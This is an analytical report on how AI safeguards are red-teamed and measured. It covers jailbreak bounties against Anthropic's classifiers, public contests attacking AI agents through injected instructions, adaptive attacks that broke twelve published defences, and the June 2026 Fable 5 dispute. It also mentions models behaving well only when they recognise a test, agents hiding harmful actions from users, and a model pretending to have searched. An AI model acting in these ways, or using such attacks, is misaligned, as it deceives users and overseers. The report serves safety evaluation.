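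An attacker who breaks nearly every model provides much less evidence. Suppose the attacker succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. A success then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, which is about 0.08 bits of evidence. Roughly 38 independent successes would provide as much evidence as one success by the attacker in Kaur's example. A failure by the same attacker provides more evidence, 0.58 bits, because failures are unusual against either kind of model.

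The table starts from a 50% chance that the model is unsafe and adds a weak attacker for comparison:

| Attacker's success rate | Chance the model is unsafe if the attack fails | If the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% against unsafe models, 10% against acceptable ones | 10% | 90% |
| 90% against unsafe models, 85% against acceptable ones | 40% | 51% |
| 10% against unsafe models, 1% against acceptable ones | 48% | 91% |

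If testers fail to break a model, that is therefore weak evidence of its safety unless they usually break unsafe models. A developer can measure how often they do by having them attack a positive control, a model the developer knows to be unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Schneier informally checks the same thing by asking security designers what else they have broken.

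A successful attack is strong evidence of a bad model only if the attacker usually fails against good ones. If Pliny can jailbreak almost any new model on the day it launches, another launch-day jailbreak barely helps a buyer choose between two models. The developer also needs to know how often its testers raise false alarms. Anthropic's auditing game was a positive control, but it could not measure that rate because it included no model without a planted flaw.

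One reproducible successful attack refutes an absolute claim, regardless of how the attacker performs against other models. Kaur treats whether the model can produce the output at all as a separate question, on which tests without failures provide almost no evidence.

Kaur's paper also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. For a 520-prompt benchmark, this happens at harm rates above about 0.13%. At the higher of these rates, however, the single failure does not count against the model. If an unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three times, a model that fails once looks more like the acceptable one. Both results are then evidence of safety, and the clean result is the stronger evidence, but this gives no reason to ignore a serious failure.

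### Comparing attack success rates

System cards and research papers often report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests on which an attack worked. Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions people draw from them. In their view, a comparison is meaningful when the rates estimate comparable quantities and each estimate is accurate.

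One study reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival method. It generated 392 answers to each request with its own method and selected the most promising one, but generated only one answer with the rival method. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. The difference between the methods may be real, but most of the reported gap could come from the number of tries.

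Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether simply repeating a request can succeed without a jailbreak. They sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model. Under favourable settings, at least one of 50 answers counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but new methods should at least have to beat plain repetition.

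The choice of requests can also distort a measurement. Those 160 supposedly harmful requests included questions about how to use adult dating apps, which a company's policy, reasonably read, would not forbid. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten requests in the political category. A high success rate on such a list may mean that the model is sensibly answering harmless requests.

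Even with good requests, an automatic judge can make two equally harmful systems appear different. Suppose each system gives harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If it misses more harmful answers from one system and wrongly flags more safe answers from the other, the measured rates can be 46% and 60%. Other researchers found that their judges often mistook safe behaviour by Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

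OpenAI used its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks to test both Astra and Sol, so its comparison avoids the worst mismatch. A reader would still need to know whether the judge made the same errors on each model, and whether OpenAI had collected the jailbreaks by attacking older models like Sol, which would favour Astra. Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red teaming that only looks for failures, since a failure can be worth finding even if nobody measures how often it happens.

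### Assumptions behind the arithmetic

The calculations for benchmarks without failures assume that the trials are independent, that the test resembles real use, and that the model does not behave differently when tested.

Benchmark prompts are often not independent, because designers produce many of them from a few templates. If the prompts come in groups of 25 and the results within each group are even slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical), 520 prompts provide only as much evidence as about 150 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate after a test without failures then rises from about 0.6% to 2%. Kaur describes this correction as rough, but such correlation certainly raises the limit.

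Sampling several responses to the same prompt causes a similar problem. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced at least one response worse than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were worse. That missing number is the one that matters to users, because they receive individual responses. Kaur checked nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

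Most tests ask each question only once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of them. For the model with the lowest rates, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Extra sampling could also reverse the ranking of two models, and even harmless changes of wording could shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. A single refusal is thus weak evidence about a request that thousands of people will make.

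The assumption that tests resemble use is harder to check. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This means that a test without failures on these benchmarks sets no limit on the failure rate in everyday use unless the developer can show how benchmark results relate to everyday use. The comparison does not show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary users.

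In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how often new OpenAI models would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after release the researchers compared the predicted rates with the real ones. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

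Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts, in the categories both covered. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. It also badly underestimated one behavior, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, which they thought they could reduce.

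Outsiders usually cannot see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. At that accuracy, an independent tester can roughly check a developer's figures for ordinary chat, but not for AI agents or deliberate attacks.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. When the researchers asked a copy of GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each conventional test as tests. It labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of simulated ones.

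Kaur points out that when a model behaves well because it recognises a test, all its answers depend on a single decision, so thousands of clean results may provide no more evidence than a few. A positive control can also mislead, because attackers may succeed against a reference model that does not hide its faults but fail against the model being tested if it does.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

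Some passes are closer to failure than others, so a tester can sometimes estimate risk before seeing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test. They estimated the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. For example, a request that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will usually pass a single test, but it still has a 0.1% risk of producing a harmful answer.

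The riskiest request in a sample of 10,000 will usually be riskier than the riskiest in a sample of 100. Jones and colleagues found that the increase often follows a regular pattern. They converted each request's probability p of producing the harmful behavior into a score, −log(−log p), and plotted the scores against the logarithm of the share of requests with a higher score. Among the riskiest requests, the points lay close to a straight line. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the score of the riskiest request in a much larger set.

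They tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all sample sizes, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also had some success forecasting how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, depending on the instructions it had received.

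These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and most of them predicted the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large samples from the same source. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model, so a developer facing such attackers could not rely on the forecast.

Angell and colleagues addressed the problem that a measurement may cover only one sentence. They sampled answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary repeated sampling and gave matching estimates. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders could not use it on most commercial models. The estimates predicted the worst cases in a held-out set well, but the researchers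 had split 7,725 rewordings of only 309 requests at random. The held-out set must have contained many rewordings of requests that the forecast had used, which made the test fairly easy.

The method of Jones and colleagues did poorly on a harder test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user messages from WildChat that were labeled "toxic", and forecast the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. An offensive first word is a narrow measure of harm, but the errors made the models look safer than they were.

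Schwarzer and Niekum traced such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight far beyond the data and that the small sample contains the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. If one kind of request turns up once in 100 million, a test of a million requests will probably miss it, while a deployment of 10 billion will include about 100. They also trained models to make the forecast more accurate. This greatly reduced the error in two artificial settings, a game in which a model guards a password and a simulated maze with traps. But they warned that a model might learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer.

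Williams and colleagues face the same limit, since a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. This helps only if someone already knows which conversations are risky or has deliberately searched for them.

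## What outside attackers have found

Failures too rare to appear in a random sample may still appear when people search for them. Since 2024, developers and governments have invited thousands of outsiders to do so. The fullest record concerns Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, because the company tested successive versions of this defence in private, and once in public. Anthropic trains these safety classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules, called a constitution. The rules set out what to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and what to block, such as recipes for mustard gas.

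### Anthropic's private bounty

For the first trial, in 2024, Anthropic picked 405 people from 800 applicants based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 183 of them took an active part. They tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by a prototype of the classifiers, to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $15,000 for a single method that worked on all ten, and partial successes earned less. An answer counted if an automatic grader found at least half as much key detail in it as in an unguarded model's answers. After a first submission, attackers learned which answers had passed and could usually try once more.

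Nobody found a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimated from usage logs that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. They filed 113 reports, nine of which contained acceptable answers to more than six questions. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained more than five acceptable answers. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all.

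The prototype had a large advantage because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. A filter that refuses that much will block many attacks, but no company could sell it. The attackers also had advantages, because Anthropic had described the system to them and the grader's feedback showed them which answers were good. Someone trying to build a weapon would have to test the answers to find that out.

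The bounty also exposed faults outside the classifiers. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let attackers read a little more of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. The highest-scoring attackers had mostly exploited the grader, earning good marks for answers that the researchers thought much less useful than an unguarded model's. They concluded that attackers target a system's weakest part, which in this trial seemed to be the scoring.

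### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then revised the classifiers so that they refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than the model alone. In automated tests, the revised version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. No single technique in those tests got answers to all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the classifiers would also stop universal jailbreaks.

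Anthropic ran a public trial of a revised version of its classifiers from 3 to 10 February 2025. The trial had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a company post with the same title as the paper, reports that 13,960 people tried it. The 339 who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days.

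On 9 February Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher, announced that somebody had passed all eight levels but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, as The Decoder (2025) reported. Four days later Anthropic announced that four entrants had passed every level on the last two days, and that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had used a universal jailbreak. It called another method borderline and the remaining two not universal, and paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

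The public found a universal jailbreak and the selected testers did not, but the trials differed too much to show that the public were better attackers. The public faced classifiers that blocked far fewer requests, and had eight questions on one subject instead of ten on several. Chance may also have played a part. If attackers needed 3,700 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, a trial of 4,700 hours would end without one about 28% of the time.

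In automated tests, Anthropic had found no technique that worked on every question, but attackers in the public trial found one within a week. They had easier conditions than a criminal would face, because the grader gave them quick feedback and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. On a live product, Anthropic could have updated the classifiers and investigated users who kept triggering them.

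### A bug, a grader and the data

Pliny the Liberator was among the first to reach the end of the public challenge, but only because of a software bug. He told Latent Space that he had passed about four levels when the interface stopped giving him new questions. He kept resubmitting his last answer, and the grader accepted it for each remaining level. VentureBeat reported at the time that the bug let testers advance without jailbreaking the model. Anthropic fixed it, said its servers had recorded no winner, and invited people to keep trying.

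Pliny was back at the first level and saw little reason to start again. He asked whether Anthropic would publish the attempts it was collecting, which he considered the real value of the exercise. On 5 February Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It did not agree to publish the data, and Pliny did not resume.

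Pliny's other complaints have mixed support. The interviewer suggested that Anthropic had changed the rules by requiring one jailbreak for all eight levels, but VentureBeat's launch report had already described the task that way. Pliny also called the grader unreliable. Anthropic acknowledged that the grader had refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, and calculated that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes. This suggests that the refusals had little effect, but rerunning a grader does not reveal mistakes that it makes consistently.

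Pliny's argument for publishing the data was reasonable. Before prizes were offered, people were working for free to improve a company's product, and outsiders could not check the grader's decisions without seeing the answers. But the full record would also have contained working jailbreaks and detailed answers about chemical weapons. Pliny later said the data could be published after a delay. That would give Anthropic time to fix the jailbreaks, but it would not make the answers safe to publish.

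### Later versions of the classifiers

Anthropic says it continued its bounty programme and moved its invited attackers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported results for four successive designs. Attackers again had eight questions, and the top reward rose from $25,000 to $35,000. The researchers counted a method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got acceptable answers to more than five questions, and as a universal jailbreak if it got them for all eight.

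The oldest design, similar to the one in the public challenge, did worst. Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. Four of these were universal jailbreaks, which the attackers estimated took them 27 hours each on average. The researchers then replaced the separate input and output filters with one classifier that judges each answer together with the question. Attackers sent this design 226,000 queries and found two high-risk vulnerabilities, one of them a universal jailbreak that took 100 hours.

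The third design reduced compute by having a lightweight classifier screen everything and a better one check whatever looked suspicious. Bounty hunters sent it 569,000 queries and found five high-risk vulnerabilities but no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues added in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

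Attackers also found no universal jailbreak in the bounty for the final design, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 queries, they found one high-risk vulnerability. This is good evidence of improvement, but weaker than it looks. Even if universal jailbreaks had been as easy to find as in the oldest design, there would have been about a 32% chance of finding none in 198,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rules for the last two designs, giving attackers sample questions with marking schemes and paying more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the improvement may be larger than the raw figures suggest.

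Anthropic's shorter account, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions one universal jailbreak of the first generation and describes the weaknesses that later testing exposed. It omits the four further universal jailbreaks and the experts' success against the third design.

Anthropic's bounty is now permanent, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to harmful questions about biology. Anthropic gives accepted attackers free access to its latest model and classifiers, and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Attackers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 during its bounty, as with the last two designs.

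### Public contests to attack AI agents

AI agents can take harmful actions as well as give out dangerous information. Gray Swan, which hosts public red-teaming contests, ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025 that tested 22 models as agents. The models came from eight developers, and some were unreleased. The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. In one of the 44 simulated jobs, they had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun for a user identified to it as 14 years old.

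*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to elicit harmful behaviour from AI agents. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants shared $171,800 in prizes. Every model failed repeatedly for every kind of harmful behaviour the organisers had set. Attackers succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they talked to the agent directly, and in 27.1% when they hid instructions in material it read.

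The researchers then chose 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. Most models, including two that had not been in the contest, broke their rules in nearly all the jobs within 10 to 100 attempts. More capable models were not much harder to attack. The contest revealed weaknesses shared by many developers' models, which a company testing only its own model might not recognise as a general problem.

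*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest to attack 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user a reply that did not reveal it. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed in some attempts. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes grew steadily until the end, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of methods.

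A rate of 0.5% is one success in 200 attempts, which would not discourage an attacker who can automate the attempts. But the contest gave attackers unusual help, since they could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, not as a forecast of real attacks. The rates also average the results of beginners and experts, and a few skilled participants accounted for a large share of the successes.

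Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model by the developer Reflection. In November, Reflection and other developers were sponsoring a larger public bounty on agents in the form companies deploy.

### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed adaptive attacks against each of 12 published defences that protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injection. Earlier researchers had done the same with defences for image classifiers. The inventors of most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks at least substantially broke all 12, and succeeded in more than 90% of attempts against most of them.

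A defence called Spotlighting marks off parts of the input to help a model keep to its user's instructions. About 1% of a benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded against it. When researchers used an automated search that adapted its attacks to the defence, more than 95% succeeded. They also held an online contest in which over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting. Participants succeeded in every contest scenario, while the ready-made attacks succeeded in none.

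These results do not show how safe a commercial product would be. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence separately, whereas a company can combine several and ban users who keep attacking. They also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could hold at all, not how hard it would be to break. Many of them worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so they were outsiders to the defences but not to the AI industry.

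### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of bounties for universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information. According to its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), it opened applications for the first on 17 July 2025, after releasing the model being tested, ChatGPT agent. *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) announced a similar bounty that September, also for a model already in use.

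OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all ten questions in a fresh chat without setting off the company's moderation. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five. OpenAI invited vetted testers, considered new applicants, and put every prompt, answer and finding under a non-disclosure agreement.

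In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. In its announcement, OpenAI did not report how many people had entered the earlier rounds, how long they had worked or whether anyone had won. The higher reward could mean that nobody had succeeded, or that OpenAI valued a success more. These bounties may well have helped OpenAI repair its safeguards, but without published results outsiders cannot use them to judge how good the safeguards are.

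### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has attacked the safeguards of most leading developers. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads its red team, compared two models released six months apart. The team needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one. AISI reported this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort, and said it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

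The increase from ten minutes to seven hours probably overstates the improvement. The team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing that attack. Davies himself called time a rough measure. Still, it is real progress that the newer model took hours of skilled work to break when a known attack had been enough for the older one.

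The progress was also uneven. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for other kinds of harmful requests. The time also varied by developer, from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributed the gains to companies' investment in classifiers and training for a few dangerous subjects, not to models becoming more intelligent. A system card can report strong safeguards on the same day that people post jailbreaks online because the two often concern different subjects. Because the gains depend on companies' investment, they are not permanent, as the decline in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol showed.

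Attackers have improved as well. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The earlier test took seven hours, but the subjects may differ, so the two figures do not show whether safeguards have stopped improving. Automation also makes these times harder to interpret, because a team may spend months building a tool and then break a new model in an afternoon.

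### The trials side by side

| Trial and target | Attackers and effort | What counted as success | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private bounty, 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype classifiers | 183 active invitees, about 4,700 hours over two months | One method for ten questions about weapons | Up to $15,000 | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet with revised classifiers | 339 people who passed at least one question, about 3,700 hours in a week | One method for eight questions about chemical weapons | $20,000, or $10,000 for passing every level by any means | Four entrants passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak |
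| Anthropic's later bounties: four designs of the classifiers | Bounty hunters, 198,000 to 695,000 queries for each design | One method for eight questions about weapons | Up to $25,000, later $35,000 | Four universal jailbreaks, then one, then none for the last two designs; experts outside the bounty broke the third |
| Gray Swan, March–April 2025: 22 models as agents | Nearly 2,000 members of the public, 1.8 million attempts in a month | An agent breaks its rules in a simulated job | $171,800 in total | All models failed |
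| Gray Swan follow-up, late 2025: 13 models as agents | 464 members of the public, 272,000 attempts in three weeks | An agent does harm and hides it from the user | $40,000 in total | All models failed, in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025: 12 published defences | Researchers with large computing budgets, and over 500 contest entrants | Mostly the measures that the defences' inventors had used | Not a bounty | All defences broken, most in over 90% of attempts |
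| OpenAI's biology bounties, since July 2025: ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | Approved applicants, effort not announced | One prompt for a set of five or ten questions | $25,000 for GPT-5, $50,000 since July 2026 | Not announced |
| UK AI Security Institute: leading models from several developers | Government red team, from ten minutes to over seven hours for each model | A reliable way to get harmful and accurate answers | None | All models broken |

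### Whether outsiders do better than insiders

Outside attackers have found failures that developers missed. The developers of most of the 12 defences had reported almost no successful attacks, and Anthropic's automated tests had not predicted the universal jailbreak of February 2025. Davies said his team had found and reported several attacks on ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers, then worked with the companies to fix the vulnerabilities.

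That does not prove that outsiders are *better* at finding failures, because none of these trials compared them with a developer's own red team working the same number of hours on the same system under the same rules. A bounty may succeed simply because it adds thousands of hours, and the company might have found the same jailbreak if its own staff had worked longer. The developer may also have already known about some of the breaks, since a company can launch a product with weaknesses it considers tolerable.

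The evidence suggests that testers' skill matters more than their number. In the public challenge, only four of nearly 14,000 entrants passed every level. In Anthropic's third design, experts with automated tools found what the bounty hunters had missed. Cunningham and colleagues did not say whether those experts worked for Anthropic, so their success does not show whether insiders or outsiders are better attackers. It does suggest that developers should worry when a large trial includes few experts, even if the testers spend many hours on it.

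A fair comparison of internal and outside testing would be fairly simple to run. The developer would freeze one version of a system, give its own team and an outside team equal time, tools and information, and have somebody else score the results. The most useful result would be the number of failures that only one team found. If the two teams found nearly the same failures, outside testing would mainly check the developer's honesty, but if their lists differed a lot, it would also be finding failures that the developer could not easily find alone.

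### Whether the breaks would have helped anyone do harm

A jailbreak can succeed under a contest's rules and still be of little use to a criminal. In Anthropic's private bounty, attackers often had to change a question so much that the answer was no longer useful. Sharma and colleagues gave a sample of the attackers' queries to a model with no safeguards, and only about 16% produced an answer good enough to count.

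Jailbreaks can also make a model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. It normally got 74% right, but only 32% under one method of attack and 49% under another. They were only partly reassured, because the loss varied so much between methods that attackers might well find one that gets past the classifiers and does less damage to the answers.

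Sharma and colleagues used their results to estimate how much help a persistent attacker might get, though they offered the estimate only as an illustration. They modeled a weapons project as a series of steps, with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each one, based on the most successful participant. Over ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time would be about 0.6%. This calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, but a real attacker could retry a failed question or look up the missing step elsewhere, and might already know most of the others.

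The evidence that AI models can help novices is better for models without safeguards. AISI found that people without scientific training who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virus experiment, compared with people who used only the internet. Nobody ran such a study with the jailbroken answers from these bounties. Researchers instead counted details in the answers, which is much cheaper and safer than asking novices to follow them. However, an answer can contain many correct details and still include one mistake that ruins the experiment.

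If an attacker gets an AI agent to send somebody's medical records to a stranger, the harm requires no further skill. A successful attack on an agent in Gray Swan's contests is therefore closer to a real crime than a half-detailed answer about chemistry is. But the contests leave it uncertain whether a real attacker could reach the agent. The simulated jobs gave every participant a place to plant instructions, and the follow-up also let them see what the agent was doing. A thief would first have to obtain that access.

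## The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 went on sale, the US government restricted it because of one jailbreak report. Anthropic had spent weeks testing the model's safeguards and had said at launch that some jailbreaks would work.

### What Anthropic claimed on 9 June

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies, through Project Glasswing, because the model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It sold Fable 5 to the public with extra classifiers. When these detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a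 switch.

Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, defines a universal jailbreak as anything that lets a user interact with a model "as if its safeguards were not present". An external bug bounty had found none in over 1,000 hours. Other outside testers had so far found none that worked on long agent tasks, though AISI had made progress towards one in a short first test. Anthropic added that it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them so slow and expensive that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

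The larger figure often quoted for this testing appeared three days later, in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had attacked the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models shows what the outsiders did, and much of it was not an attack on Fable 5 itself:

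| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days; still testing at launch | Answers to single questions about cyberattacks within hours; later, several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a whole one |
| Public bounty, run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one fairly simple task |
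| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one method, about five more on another | The model exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |

The outside efforts with a stated length total little more than the bounty's 1,000 hours, unless the teams were large. Most of the thousands of hours must therefore have come from Anthropic's staff, government testers and others whose time the company did not list separately. Testing the filters on Opus 4.8 let the public attack them without access to a Mythos-class model. But one part of the safeguards has to be fitted to each model, so the two models' safeguards were not identical. The bounty hunters also could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's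 API or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do.

An unnamed partner found that Fable 5 did not comply with any single harmful request about cyberattacks, even when the partner tried 30 published jailbreaks. AISI got answers to single requests within hours using methods it developed for the purpose. Known attacks had also failed against OpenAI's o1, while an adaptive attack had worked.

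Anthropic also made a prediction that outsiders could test: the classifiers would withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". AISI had spent roughly two days attacking them when Anthropic launched the model, and it thought changes to its attack might still let it complete a whole task. AISI warned against treating the times it reported as a measure of robustness, because it had been adapting its methods to a new kind of test.

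### Pliny's screenshots

Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with what he said were the model's standing instructions.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had not jailbroken Fable 5's safety systems. According to the company, he had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly every language model, but he had not bypassed the classifiers, which work separately. The company said that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It added that a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content past the safeguards.

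Anyone with the screenshots and some expertise can judge whether Pliny's answers were common knowledge, but only Anthropic has the records that show which model wrote them. The two models would be easy to mix up, since Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, but SecurityWeek does not say whether that was Anthropic's explanation. If the answers were as harmless as the company said, Pliny's demonstration did not contradict the launch claim, which was about universal jailbreaks. It showed that the model's own refusals were easier to get past than the product as a whole.

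### Amazon's report and the export order

The more consequential challenge came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon told Axios that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

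On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then phoned at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that the formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. and put both models under export controls. Mowshowitz commented that "No good policy gets announced shortly after 5pm eastern on a Friday."

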